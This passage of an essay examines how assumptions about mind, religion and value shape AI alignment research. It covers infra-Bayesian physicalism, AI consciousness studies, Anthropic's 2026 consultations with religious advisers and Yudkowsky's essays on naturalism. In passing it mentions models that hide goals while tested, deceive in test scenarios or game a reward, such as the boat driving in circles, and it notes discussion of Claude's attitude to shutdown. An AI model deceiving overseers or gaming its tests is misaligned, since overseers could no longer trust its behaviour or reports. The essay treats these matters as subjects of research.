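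Naturalism could get into the design in one place, the set of hypotheses the AI can consider. A commenter called kokotajlod asked that the AI at least be able to consider that the world isn't physical at bottom, since people don't yet know that it is. Bensinger agreed that such an agent should in principle be able to consider anything a person can. But he doubted that this would matter in practice, and thought designers might have to leave out strange hypotheses so that they could check the machine's reasoning before using it. Another commenter pointed out that a hypothesis with a low starting probability can recover if the evidence supports it, but one that starts at zero stays at zero, because updating multiplies the starting probability. If designers left God out of the machine's hypotheses, it could never conclude that God exists, whatever it observed. That would be a theological assumption,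 even though the designers made it for convenience.

Researchers have not settled how to fix AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct repair, a version that predicts its own actions along with its percepts. They proved that even in their simplest test, where the environment copies each action back, this version never reliably learns to expect the copy for some sequences of actions. With a small correction to the probabilities, it does learn any environment that involves no chance. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose the troublesome actions itself. They also praise an earlier repair from researchers at MIRI, though it still assumes unlimited computing power.

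This matters mainly to people who want a mathematical theory of ideal agents. Today's language models are not based on AIXI, and they can describe both the data centres they run on and the damage an anvil would do to a server.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The most ambitious attempt at naturalized induction, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021), includes a theory of what matters. It starts from the observation that the laws of physics don't specify what a particular camera will see. An agent like AIXI has to add "bridge rules" that translate from particles to pixels, and these rules are long and ugly. They can also lead to bad reasoning. If somebody throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black, a physicist would consider this trivial. But for an agent that describes everything in terms of its own pixels, "all black" is a very simple condition, so the agent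 takes seriously the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever the pixels go black.

Kosoy and Appel instead have the agent describe the universe from no particular point of view and then look for itself in that description. Each of the agent's hypotheses covers both the physical world and the outputs of computer programs, including programs whose outputs it hasn't worked out. The two are linked, so if a computer is calculating a sum, the number that will appear on the screen matches the answer.

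This link gives a test for whether the universe is running a program. The agent imagines the program outputting 0, then 1, and compares the physical worlds that would result. If the worlds differ, the universe is running the program, and if not, there is no sign that it is.

The agent can apply the test to itself, because it is a program and can know its own code. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy gives the example of a red room. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers its own program with "red room" as the input. It then checks whether the world would look different if the program's output were "raise the left hand" instead of "raise the right hand". If so, the hypothesis implies that a copy of the agent is looking at a red room somewhere, and the agent can work this out without a separate bridge rule.

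The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with the ignorance of an agent that is smaller than the universe it lives in and so can't hold a complete model of it. Kosoy's agent has a set of probability distributions, rather than the single one an ordinary Bayesian has, and judges each plan by the worst case in the set.

A dualist could accept nearly everything so far, at least as an account of how machines should reason, but would have difficulty with the agent's goals. Kosoy and Appel take what they call a computationalist stance, which holds that value belongs to computations and not to the physical things that carry them out. An agent that wants paperclips therefore has to want the universe to run a program that simulates a world with paperclips in it, and has no reason to prefer real paperclips to simulated ones. Kosoy told Filan that anyone who adopts the theory is "committing to computationalism".

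The word "physicalism" in the theory's name is therefore a poor guide to who can accept it. Tom is a physicalist, but a machine that treated simulated people as just as good as real ones would alarm him. Ruth, the theist, would find this part of the theory much easier to accept.

Tom also can't easily change the goals and keep the rest of the theory. Kosoy explained that an agent that cares directly about physical things again needs rules for translating from particles to those things, which brings back the old problems.

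Another consequence, the monotonicity principle, will appeal to few people of any outlook. Roughly, an agent of this kind must regard a universe that runs more programs as at least as good as one that runs fewer. It can't want a program not to run, even if the program is a person in agony. This is because the agent can never be certain that a program isn't running, since there might always be a finer level of physics that it hasn't discovered. It judges plans by the worst case, so preferring that the program not run wouldn't change its choices. Such an agent must also regard the end of the universe as the worst possible outcome, while most people would consider some outcomes worse.

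In a comment a year after the original post, Kosoy called the theory's conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. The theory was still her best guess about naturalized induction. PreDCA, a proposal she had already designed for aligning AI, depends on it, so the assumption about value extends beyond pure theory.

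### Emulated human minds

Some proposals rely on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to reproduce its workings on a computer. In 2012 Paul Christiano, who later led alignment work at OpenAI, described how one might use an emulation to define a goal for a powerful AI. What people value is hard to write down, but one could mathematically describe a person thinking about the question for a very long time, with a huge computer to help. The AI's goal would be to do whatever that imaginary person finally recommended, so nobody would have to define goodness in advance. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution.

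The proposal assumes that an emulated person would reach the same judgements as the original. This is a claim about behaviour, so a property dualist like David Chalmers can accept it. A substance dualist who thinks the soul moves the brain has reason to expect even an accurate copy of the brain to fail, perhaps by giving no answers or by confidently giving nonsensical ones. A Thomist might expect the copy to be worst at understanding what is good, which is the ability the proposal depends on.

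Whether the copy would have experiences is a separate question. If it would, running it for a thousand years of solitary thought might be a terrible thing to do to someone. Otherwise there is nobody to mistreat, and the recommendations might be just as good. So people who reject computationalism have fewer moral objections to using emulations as advisers, but much stronger objections to the idea that humanity could keep up with AI by uploading itself, because they would expect the people who uploaded to be dead.

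None of this is close to practical. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is not a working emulation. Researchers who want a machine to imitate human judgement now mostly train language models on what people write, and they can do this without believing that the model is a person.

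### Consciousness and welfare

Researchers who study whether AI systems are conscious have to rely on a theory of mind. Their work is mostly separate from alignment research, though some laboratories do both. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues used scientific theories of human consciousness to list 14 properties that would make an AI system more likely to be conscious. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when it is available to many separate parts of the mind at once, so they looked for AI systems with a workspace shared by many parts. They found no strong candidates for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one.

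The method depends on computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Butlin and his colleagues openly adopted it as a working hypothesis, partly because, if it is true, examining how an AI system works can reveal something about whether the system is conscious. They did the same in a 2025 follow-up, *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*.

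None of the 14 properties on the list came from integrated information theory, one of the better-known scientific theories of consciousness. The researchers set it aside because it conflicts with functionalism. The theory holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, so the same program could be conscious on one kind of hardware and not on another. Tom would say they set aside the right answer, or at least something closer to it. Neuroscientist Anil Seth's *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) argues that consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case a system could have every property on the list without being conscious.

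Still, the assumption excludes fewer people than one might expect. Chalmers, the property dualist, co-wrote the 2025 paper. He thinks that any system with the right organisation has experience, so he can treat computations as evidence of consciousness without thinking that consciousness is just computation. A theist like Ruth could do the same.

People can also act on the possibility that AI is conscious without believing that it is. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its models end abusive conversations, though it said it was highly uncertain whether they had any moral status. The measure costs almost nothing, so even a small probability of moral status might justify it. But people who think functionalism has a 5 percent chance of being true would probably disagree about expensive measures with people who put the chance at 80 percent.

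### Whose values?

Even an AI system that reliably follows instructions needs someone to decide what those instructions should be. Miller (2022) argues in *The religion problem in AI alignment* that a mostly secular field is badly placed to do this. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who describes himself as a "Darwinian atheist", starts from the usual description of alignment as making AI systems fit human values. He says that more than 80 percent of people are religious to some degree, and that many of them get their most important values from religion. He concludes that researchers who ignore religion are trying to align AI with a small and unusual part of humanity.

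He doesn't expect religion to fade in time to solve the problem, because people in religious countries tend to have more children. Nigeria, which he describes as 92 percent religious, had about 219 million people when he wrote, and he cites a projection of 401 million for 2050.

Miller thinks religious values may also be unusually hard for a machine to learn. Researchers often train systems on people's ratings of the results, but people can't rate outcomes they experience after death, such as reaching heaven. A devout Buddhist might most want to be free of strong preferences, which conflicts with the aim of a system designed to satisfy them. Miller writes that alignment remains unsolved "if we can't develop AI systems that are aligned with these values."

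This last step goes too far. Christians who want above all to go to heaven don't expect their dentist to get them there, and they may not expect it of an AI either. They might want it to answer questions about scripture accurately, respect the Sabbath and otherwise leave the matter to God. A Christian who replied to Miller said that the afterlife is relatively unimportant to her and many other devout believers, and that glorifying God through how they live matters most. An AI can help with that without any information from the afterlife. Miller said he was at most 70 percent confident in any of his arguments, and he still wanted heavy investment in aligning AI with secular values.

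A commenter called Zach made the more basic objection that almost all alignment researchers work on questions such as what is going on inside an AI and how to get it to do what people tell it to do. The answers hardly depend on what people value, he argued, so research that took religion into account "would look identical" to current research. He added that many people believe preventing AI from killing everyone is most of the problem, and that getting from there to a future everybody likes would be relatively easy.

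Miller replied that he had thought the whole point of alignment was to align AI with what humans want. He suspected that, if it wasn't, "alignment" really meant alignment with the secular priorities of AI researchers around San Francisco. He also saw no reason to think that satisfying everyone would be the easier part, since religious and political conflicts would themselves be dangerous once the parties had powerful AI.

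They were partly talking about different things. Dung separates technical alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend) from ethical alignment (choosing the right goals). Zach is right about much technical work. The teams that looked for the hidden objective would have used the same methods to look for a different one, such as promoting a religion.

But Dung also argues, in a manuscript not yet peer-reviewed, that the technical results contain value judgements. His main example is a 2022 study of a popular training method, in which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic paid raters to compare a chatbot's answers. The researchers wanted to make the chatbot helpful and harmless, and let the raters decide what those words meant. They reported that they could combine the method with training in specialised skills "without any degradation in alignment". Whether that is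 true depends on whether the raters were right about what is helpful. Dung calls such statements mixed claims, because they describe cause and effect using a term that contains a value judgement. If long, difficult answers are more helpful than raters think, the method works less well than the results suggest.

A religious example makes the connection with Miller clearer. Suppose a Muslim asks a chatbot how to pay for a house, and it recommends an ordinary mortgage. Many Muslims believe that Islam forbids paying interest, so a Muslim rater might mark the answer as useless, while a secular rater might mark it as very helpful. As Zach says, the engineers would run the same training program on either set of ratings. But the resulting chatbots would differ, and in either case the engineers could report that the chatbot had become more helpful.

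Researchers could avoid the problem by stating their results as conditionals, such as "if these raters' judgements are a good guide to helpfulness, then the method makes the system more helpful". Someone who distrusted the raters could still accept that statement. Dung finds that researchers seldom write this way, and that none of the abstracts he checked identifies an assumption as ethical. He grants that his criticism doesn't apply to some work, such as basic interpretability research on very simple systems.

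### Locking values in

Wei Dai, another commenter on Miller's essay, had the opposite worry, that AI systems might serve religious values too faithfully. Someone who values faith might ask an AI to protect their faith from doubt, and a capable system could do that so well that they would never change their mind about anything important. Dai thought this would do great harm. He hoped AI could instead encourage people to reason well, and expected them to then drop their false religious beliefs. He admitted that nobody yet understands good reasoning well enough to build such a system safely.

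Miller answered that Dai's plan would change people's values to suit somebody else, rather than align AI with human values, and he thought that in practice powerful elites would use it as propaganda. Religious people also disagree with Dai about what good reasoning is, and some put revelation above experiment and tradition above open-mindedness. His plan would assume from the start that his ideas about good reasoning are right.

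Dai's fear is still reasonable, and it applies beyond religion. An AI could protect a committed communist or atheist from doubt in the same way. Many believers would also hate the idea, because they think faith has to be free.

The best-known attempt to avoid choosing between people's values is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would then act on the wishes most people turned out to share. Where their wishes still conflicted, it would mostly avoid acting.

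Zach thought this approach would be best no matter how religious people were. Miller replied that it works only to the extent that people would agree. He listed some who might not, including believers who long for the end of the world and people who think humanity should stop having children. Disagreement from small groups like these doesn't refute the proposal, since it requires broad agreement, not unanimity. Persistent disagreement among Christians, Muslims, Hindus and atheists would be a bigger problem, because it might leave the AI with very little to act on.

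The phrase "knew more" raises another difficulty. People who knew more would presumably stop believing in God if there is none, and the AI would act on what they would want as atheists, whereas they would become Christians if Christianity is true. The proposal is fair in the sense that it favours whoever is right. But the machine doing the extrapolating will use its own beliefs about what is true, and a machine that could never consider God's existence would extrapolate every believer into an unbeliever. Many believers would also deny that a person comes to faith by knowing more and thinking faster.

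Another commenter asked Miller whether he would call an AI misaligned if it came to believe in God. Under the technical definition, that depends only on whether the AI still did what its designers intended. The answer is less comfortable under coherent extrapolated volition, because the AI's new belief would change what it thought everyone else would want.

### Using an assumption without believing it

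A researcher could check the proofs of infra-Bayesian physicalism or look for a global workspace in a chatbot without believing the assumptions behind either. Their results would be as good as anyone's, though they would state them as conditional on those assumptions. Not believing the assumptions might make them less willing to spend ten years on the work, but it wouldn't make them less competent at it.

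Assumptions about mind or value become riskier when somebody acts on the research that relies on them. It is safe to study an ideal agent that values simulated people as highly as real ones, but much less safe to build one if nobody knows whether simulated people feel anything. So the research areas that rest on a disputed theory of mind or value most need people who doubt that theory, and the need grows as the work gets closer to use.

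| Research area | Assumption | Who might reject it | What goes wrong if people act on it and it is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability, behavioural tests | People can usefully describe a system's behaviour in terms of goals | Few people, whatever their view of minds | Researchers misread what the system will do |
| Training on human ratings | The raters' judgements are a good guide to what is helpful or harmless | People whose values differ from the raters' | The system serves some users badly, though the results look good |
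| AIXI | The agent stands outside the world it predicts | Anyone designing a real machine | The machine can't foresee damage to itself |
| Naturalized induction | The machine's thinking is a physical process | Few people, since even believers in human souls can accept it for machines | The machine misjudges what could change its thinking |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Value belongs to computations, and running more of them is never worse | Searle, Tom, and anyone who thinks some lives are worse than none | The machine may replace people with simulations or keep suffering going |
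| Emulated advisers | A copy of a brain's workings would judge as the person would | Substance dualists who think the soul moves the brain | The AI follows bad advice |
| AI consciousness and welfare | The right computations are enough for consciousness | Searle, Thomists and supporters of integrated information theory | People protect systems that feel nothing |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | People would largely agree if they knew more and thought for longer | People who expect lasting moral or religious disagreement | The AI does very little, or imposes some people's values on the rest |

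## What have people with other worldviews contributed?

One good contribution from a Catholic or a dualist refutes the claim that people with their outlook can't do alignment work. But more contributions wouldn't show that such people find the field as easy to enter as atheists do, because a count of contributions leaves out those who gave up before making any.

### Technical research

Religious researchers who do technical work are the hardest to identify. An interpretability paper doesn't show whether its author is religious, and guessing from names or universities would be unreliable. A count of researchers who have declared their beliefs therefore misses those who do ordinary technical work and don't mention religion. The cases that can be identified are mostly projects that openly draw on a religious tradition.

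*Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes four principles for AI systems, drawn largely from Buddhism. A "mindful" system would monitor its own processes for hidden sub-goals. "Emptiness", the teaching that nothing has a fixed essence, would keep the system from clinging to any single objective. "Non-duality" would weaken its distinction between itself and others, giving it less reason to compete with them. These three might produce a harmless but indifferent machine, so the researchers added "boundless care", a motive to relieve suffering.

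They tested the idea by prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o to reflect on the principles, and it gave safer answers on AILuminate, a standard set of hazardous requests. The result is modest because a prompt only gives a model instructions, and a model with a hidden goal could follow them while being tested. The principle of emptiness also has an obvious drawback, since a system that holds all its objectives loosely will do the same with the good ones.

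Buddhism can suggest alignment experiments that anyone can run, but people can also reach similar ideas without it. Researchers at AE Studio, a software company that funds its own alignment work, trained language models to represent themselves and other people more similarly, an approach they took from the neuroscience of empathy. The models then deceived others much less often in test scenarios. Less deception isn't always better behaviour, though, since in one scenario answering honestly meant telling a burglar where the valuables were.

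Tim Hwang has run experiments with Christian texts at the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence. *FaithfulBench* (2026) summarises the results. Giving a model passages of scripture along with its task raised its score on VirtueBench, the institute's own test of virtue under pressure, but only for large models. Scripture also changed how models played the Ultimatum Game when they had room to deliberate. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. A higher score doesn't by itself show that the religious content made the difference, since a page of Marcus Aurelius might work as well.

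Other researchers have measured how well chatbots serve religious users. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) compared models' scores on a general benchmark of human flourishing with their scores on a Christian version. Models consistently scored lower on the Christian version, and neither larger models nor standard safety training reliably closed the gap. This supports part of Geoffrey Miller's complaint that alignment researchers neglect religious values, although a low score is a fault only if the user wanted Christian advice.

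Kadous and Olsen (2026) avoid that problem in *JaleesBench* by asking whether a chatbot's advice upholds the faith the user professes, in this case Islam. They also review earlier tests of what models know about Islam. On one test of Islamic law, the best model answered only 68 percent of questions correctly and made things up 21 percent of the time. A Muslim who asks a chatbot how to buy a house without paying interest therefore has reason to check the answer, even if it is meant to respect Islam.

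Others have built on this work. *FaithfulBench* extends the question from Islam to several religions, and Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* announces a similar project. Gerrit Gong, a senior leader of the Latter-day Saints, had proposed a "Faith and Ethics AI Evaluation" in a speech published by The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2025).

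Training models to do well on such tests could produce the kind of AI Wei Dai warned about, one that protects its users' beliefs so well that they never change their minds. A good priest or imam sometimes helps people think through a serious doubt, and a benchmark that counted this as undermining their faith would wrongly penalise models for doing the same.

### A dualist on machines with souls

Non-physicalists have contributed arguments too, including David Chalmers's case that machines will greatly surpass people. In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, Brian Cutter, a philosopher at Notre Dame who has also published an argument for God's existence, asks what follows for AI if human beings have immaterial souls.

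Cutter thinks many people are too quick to say that machines can't have souls. If intelligent aliens landed tomorrow, a substance dualist would presumably grant that they had souls, despite their different bodies and history. It is hard to see why an equally intelligent machine should be treated differently just because engineers built it. He also suggests that a soul may come to any physical system that is fit to work with one. He concludes that if substance dualism is true and people build AI with general, human-like intelligence, there is a middling chance that some AI systems will have souls.

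Alan Turing made a similar point in 1950, but he argued from premises he rejected and spent only a page or so on it. Cutter takes the premises seriously and works out how probable the conclusion is. A physicalist could have written the paper but would have had little reason to. The paper also fills a gap in work on AI welfare, where researchers mostly assume that consciousness depends on computation and so offer substance dualists almost no guidance.

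### The March 2026 meeting at Anthropic

Anthropic invited about 15 Christians to its San Francisco headquarters on 30 and 31 March 2026 to discuss its chatbot, Claude. They came from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business, according to a Washington Post report republished by Beliefnet (2026). Those who have spoken publicly include Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest in Silicon Valley, and Brian Patrick Green, a practising Catholic who teaches technology ethics at Santa Clara University. Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister, published his own account, *Near the Room Where it Happens*, with AI and Faith, the organisation he directs.

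Meghan Sullivan, a Notre Dame philosopher who attended one of the company's meetings with Christians, told the Associated Press that staff first explained the models in lay terms and the guests then responded (ABC News, *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion*, 2026). In March they discussed how Claude should talk to people who are grieving or at risk of harming themselves, and what attitude it should take to being shut down. They also asked whether Claude could be a "child of God", though Green said that AI sentience was not a core topic.

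An anonymous participant told the Post that the guests spent most of their time with the interpretability team. Some staff didn't want to rule out that they were making a creature to whom they owed moral duties, while others didn't find that way of thinking helpful. Several senior people became visibly emotional.

Cootsona's account shows how hard it can be to use religious advice. Staff described an earlier discussion about what Claude should say to someone in despair. A Catholic had suggested that Claude could remind the person that they are a child of God and that repentance offers a way back. A Buddhist had answered that the problem is attachment and that people should remember they have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to integrate the two, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that. A hospital chaplain would find out what the patient believes and speak to that. Claude could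 do the same, but that would be adapting to each user rather than combining the traditions into one view.

It is unclear what the meeting changed. Participants told Scientific American (*The pope is warning about AI*) that the aim was to help refine Claude's "constitution", the document describing the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have. Green recalled that everyone was keen to listen, but that there was also a question of what to do with the information afterwards.

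Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports one concrete result, but it came from a different session, with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. The participants had discussed how a mentor can serve as an outside conscience. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before actions with serious consequences. Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests when the researchers built the tool into the way it makes decisions.

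Anthropic gave no figures, and it doesn't yet know how much of the improvement comes from the reminder and how much from the pause. The same question applies to Hwang's experiments, because scripture changed play in the Ultimatum Game when the models had room to deliberate. If most of the improvement comes from the pause, the scholars' idea was still useful, but the moral content of the reminder matters less than it seems to.

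### A wider circle of advisers

Anthropic invited people from more traditions in late April, including Jews, Hindus, Sikhs, Latter-day Saints and Greek Orthodox Christians. Jenna Nicholas, a venture capitalist and a Bahá'í, describes two days at the company that month in *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (Religion News Service, 2026). One of the main questions was how to train Claude to make people less lonely rather than lonelier. By May the company had consulted people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

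Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and former computer engineer, sent Anthropic a 35-page critique of the constitution. According to The Indian Express's *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude’s values*, he argued that morality can't be reduced to a list of rules and asked whose values were involved in the company's attempt to cultivate "human-like qualities" in Claude. In a conversation about Claude's welfare, Navon thought the staff regarded Claude as very probably conscious, and he pointed out that they were still making it work for people. By his account, they replied that every lab does this and that they were at least being nice to theirs, and he called them "nice slave owners."

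Navon's objection is a serious one to the usual aim of alignment, which is to make AI systems do what people intend. There is nothing wrong with that aim if a system is only a tool, but if it is a person, somebody has to explain why its makers may shape its desires so that it is happy to serve. Treating the system well doesn't resolve the objection, because Navon was objecting to owning it.

Charles Camosy, a Catholic moral theologian, also took part and reached the opposite conclusion about current models. He was impressed by them at first, but after returning to basic principles about what consciousness is and where it comes from, he decided that they have no significant moral status. He also denied that Anthropic had pushed participants towards a view. A religious background evidently doesn't determine what someone concludes about this, and Anthropic can't have sought only people who would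 agree with it.

*Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*, a New York Times article republished by the Indian Express, draws on interviews with 20 of the thinkers who took part. Many had doubted that AI could have feelings, but many left ready to take the question seriously. Christopher Olah, the Anthropic co-founder behind the meetings, grew up among evangelicals and later left Christianity. He told the Times that he was "genuinely uncertain" whether AI models are conscious.

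Some of the Christians who came in March had wondered whether Anthropic was looking for political allies, since it was in a dispute with the Trump administration. All four participants who spoke to the Post came away thinking the staff were sincere. But the company chose its guests, and it required many of those it consulted over the year to sign nondisclosure agreements, so outsiders can't easily check what came of the advice. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, questioned in Scientific American whether it makes sense to try to work out what executives really mean. She suggested looking at what the companies do and at their business incentives.

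The guests also had less influence than employees do, since an invited adviser can raise a problem but the staff decide whether to act on it. Cootsona understood the staff to be saying that a wholly secular framework reaches its limits on some questions, not that they needed to hire theologians.

### Consultations by other companies

OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable with religious leaders in New York in spring 2026. The organiser, the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, planned more in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice* quotes several critics. Rumman Chowdhury, whose nonprofit tests AI systems, called such talks "at best a distraction" from questions about regulation and power. Brian Boyd of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, saw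 the effort as partly public relations.

ABC News reports that Meta, Google and Amazon have sent people to the Vatican. Microsoft's contacts go back further, and in 2020 it signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles drawn up by a Vatican academy.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral views. Averaging would be hard with the advice Cootsona heard about despair, because there is no midpoint between having a soul and not having one. Altman has also said he is "very uncomfortable" with giving AI models religious power.

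### Could religion make AI behave better?

Bill Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, believes AI companies should go much further than consultation. In *Build an Angel, Not a Demigod*, he argues that religious commitment changes how people behave and that laboratories should try to reproduce the effect in machines. He says religious commitment does more than secular programmes to increase charitable giving and volunteering, and to keep people away from crime and drugs. Professional ethicists, by contrast, behave no better than their colleagues, and one study found them slightly less likely to pay their conference fees.

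He suggests training models on a version of original sin, so that they distrust their own apparently good intentions, and on the Hindu idea of dharma, so that they stick to their duties and don't seek power. He cites Hwang's experiments as early evidence. He also reports Hwang's estimate that leading models have already absorbed Christian writing equal to about 15 English Wikipedias.

That estimate is a problem for Drexel's view. If training on a huge amount of theology made a system good, today's models should already be highly moral. His comparison with ethicists also counts against him, since they have read a great deal about morality and it hasn't improved them. A model trained on the Bible and Aquinas seems more like the ethicist than like the believer who gives up drinking.

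Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to the whole approach. He told the Associated Press that people often treat religion as a rule book from which anyone can extract moral principles. Scholars have argued against this view for decades, because religious life also consists of rituals, relationships and improvisation. A man who stays sober through his church, for example, has friends there who will notice if he misses a Sunday. It isn't obvious what would take the place of those friends for a language model. Keane adds that the rule-book view favours religions built around scripture and distorts the others.

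The human evidence is also weaker than Drexel suggests, since prisoners who join a religious programme may already be more determined to change than those who don't. And he describes most alignment worries as worries about selfish machines, which leaves out simpler failures, such as the program that drove its boat in circles without any selfish intentions.

Still, laboratories could cheaply test a narrower version of his proposal. They could train one model on material about original sin and another on the same amount of secular material about self-deception, and compare how often each conceals its mistakes. Drexel doesn't mention his own beliefs in the essay, and researchers running the test wouldn't need to share them. They would, however, need a better target than his title offers, because Christians believe that some angels rebelled.

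### Religious and conservative advocacy

Religious leaders have also taken the issue to governments. In May 2025 two American evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, published a letter asking President Trump to pursue useful AI tools but not autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Such machines are also the main worry of secular alignment researchers, whom Trump might not have listened to. Gina Christian (2026) reports in *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* that the American Catholic bishops have since formed a task force on AI and begun meeting technology leaders and lawmakers.

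Other advocates have tried to reach conservatives on political grounds. Shortly after Trump won the 2024 election, staff at AE Studio published *Making a conservative case for alignment* on LessWrong. They argued that very powerful AI might arrive under a Republican government, and that people worried about it had mostly neglected to talk to Republicans. They thought the case was easy to make because keeping humanity in control of its own future is conservative in the most basic sense. They also argued that alignment research can make AI more useful, which gives a government that wants to beat China a reason to fund it.

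Miller took a harsher approach at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. Though an atheist, he told an audience that included many religious people that the AI industry shares almost none of their values, and he described its people as secular, liberal and globalist. This may be effective at turning conservatives against AI companies, but much of the description also fits the people who first warned about AI, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, and many of those now working on alignment. Listeners who learned to distrust AI developers for being secular liberals would have the same reason to distrust these people.

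The AE Studio approach avoids this problem because it appeals to what conservatives already want and doesn't depend on disliking anyone. But a politician persuaded mainly by the race with China may lose interest in safety as soon as it slows the race down.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. They did not need a common worldview to agree on this demand, although signing a statement is much easier than working in the same research group for years.

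## How did secular and naturalist assumptions enter the community's norms?

Eliezer Yudkowsky included his views about God and the mind in the essays that LessWrong still asks newcomers to read, so many of the people who came to AI alignment through the forum encountered an argument for naturalism.

A community can pass on an outlook by admitting or trusting only people who hold certain beliefs, by excluding some debates regardless of what anyone believes, or by expecting newcomers to know certain texts, which they are free to reject. LessWrong clearly has a reading list, and it has had something like a rule about topics. Its written guidance for newcomers sets no belief test, but one of Yudkowsky's early essays gives readers a reason to apply one privately.

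### Reductionism in the Sequences

A central lesson of the Sequences is reductionism. In his 2008 post "Reductionism," Yudkowsky uses the example of a Boeing 747. Engineers model the airflow over its wings and its whole flight separately, because nobody could calculate the path of every particle. But he says these levels exist only in the engineers' models, and the plane itself consists of particles obeying the laws of physics, with no extra laws for wings.

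A religious engineer could accept reductionism about planes, but Yudkowsky applies it to minds as well. In *Excluding the Supernatural* (2008), he adopts the historian Richard Carrier's definition of the supernatural as anything mental that isn't made of non-mental parts. A thought is natural under this definition if it consists of neurons firing, because no single neuron thinks. Believers don't usually suppose that God or the soul is made of mindless parts, so both count as supernatural, and a consistent reductionist has to reject them. *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008) also argues against David Chalmers's property dualism. If experience adds nothing to what the brain does physically, Yudkowsky argues, then Chalmers's experiences play no part in causing him to write books about experience, which Yudkowsky finds absurd.

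Readers who accept the whole series therefore end up with a position on God, souls and consciousness, even if they came for advice on how to think. Yudkowsky estimated that 60 percent of the Sequences is standard positions and only 15 percent is original, according to LessWrong's guide for new users. Atheism is a standard position among academic philosophers. Yudkowsky's claim about what religious belief reveals about a scientist was more unusual.

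### The scientist who believes in spirits

Yudkowsky made this claim in *Outside the Laboratory* (2007). He imagines an apprentice shepherd who has learned to count sheep but stares blankly when asked to count apples. Anyone would suspect that the apprentice doesn't really understand counting. He then imagines a scientist who runs careful experiments at work but believes in a spirit world at home and says that observation can't settle religious questions. He concludes that this person "literally doesn't know why you have to look at things". He argues that scientists run experiments because a belief can reliably match the world only if the world has somehow affected the believer, and that this is as true of spirits as of medicines.

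The scientist might answer that the spirits spoke in her heart. Yudkowsky replies that this would be an observation like any other, so the ordinary rule for evidence applies:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the experience is if spirits exist than if they don't. Suppose the odds on spirits start at 1 to 1,000 and an inner voice is five times as likely if they are real. The odds rise to 1 to 200, so spirits are still very improbable.

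At the end of the essay, Yudkowsky says that such beliefs make him wonder whether he can trust the scientist even in her own field, especially on open or controversial questions. He doesn't mention AI or hiring. But alignment is mostly open questions, so a reader who accepts the essay has a reason to trust a religious alignment researcher less.

The essay appealed to atheists who had no connection with AI. In *The unfortunate prerequisites and consequences of partitioning your mind* (2007), the biologist and atheist blogger PZ Myers quoted it under the words "Somebody gets it." Myers agreed with Yudkowsky about religion but later dismissed the idea of copying a human brain onto a computer, which many rationalists took seriously.

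The argument works best against people who exempt religion from evidence altogether, and many believers don't. The philosopher Richard Swinburne, a Christian, used Bayes's theorem, the rule behind the calculation above, to argue in *The Existence of God* (1979) that God probably exists. Ruth, the hypothetical theist who puts probabilities on most things, could do the same. She and Swinburne may assign the wrong probabilities, but they understand why beliefs need evidence.

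Even someone who does exempt religion from scientific method may understand the method well, just as doctors who smoke usually know what smoking does. One could test whether religious scientists do worse research on open questions, but Yudkowsky offers no data on it. He also states in the essay, as established science, that the universe "is not divided into mind and matter". A dualist who agrees with everything he says about sheep and apples would dispute that claim, but a reader could easily accept it as part of the same lesson.

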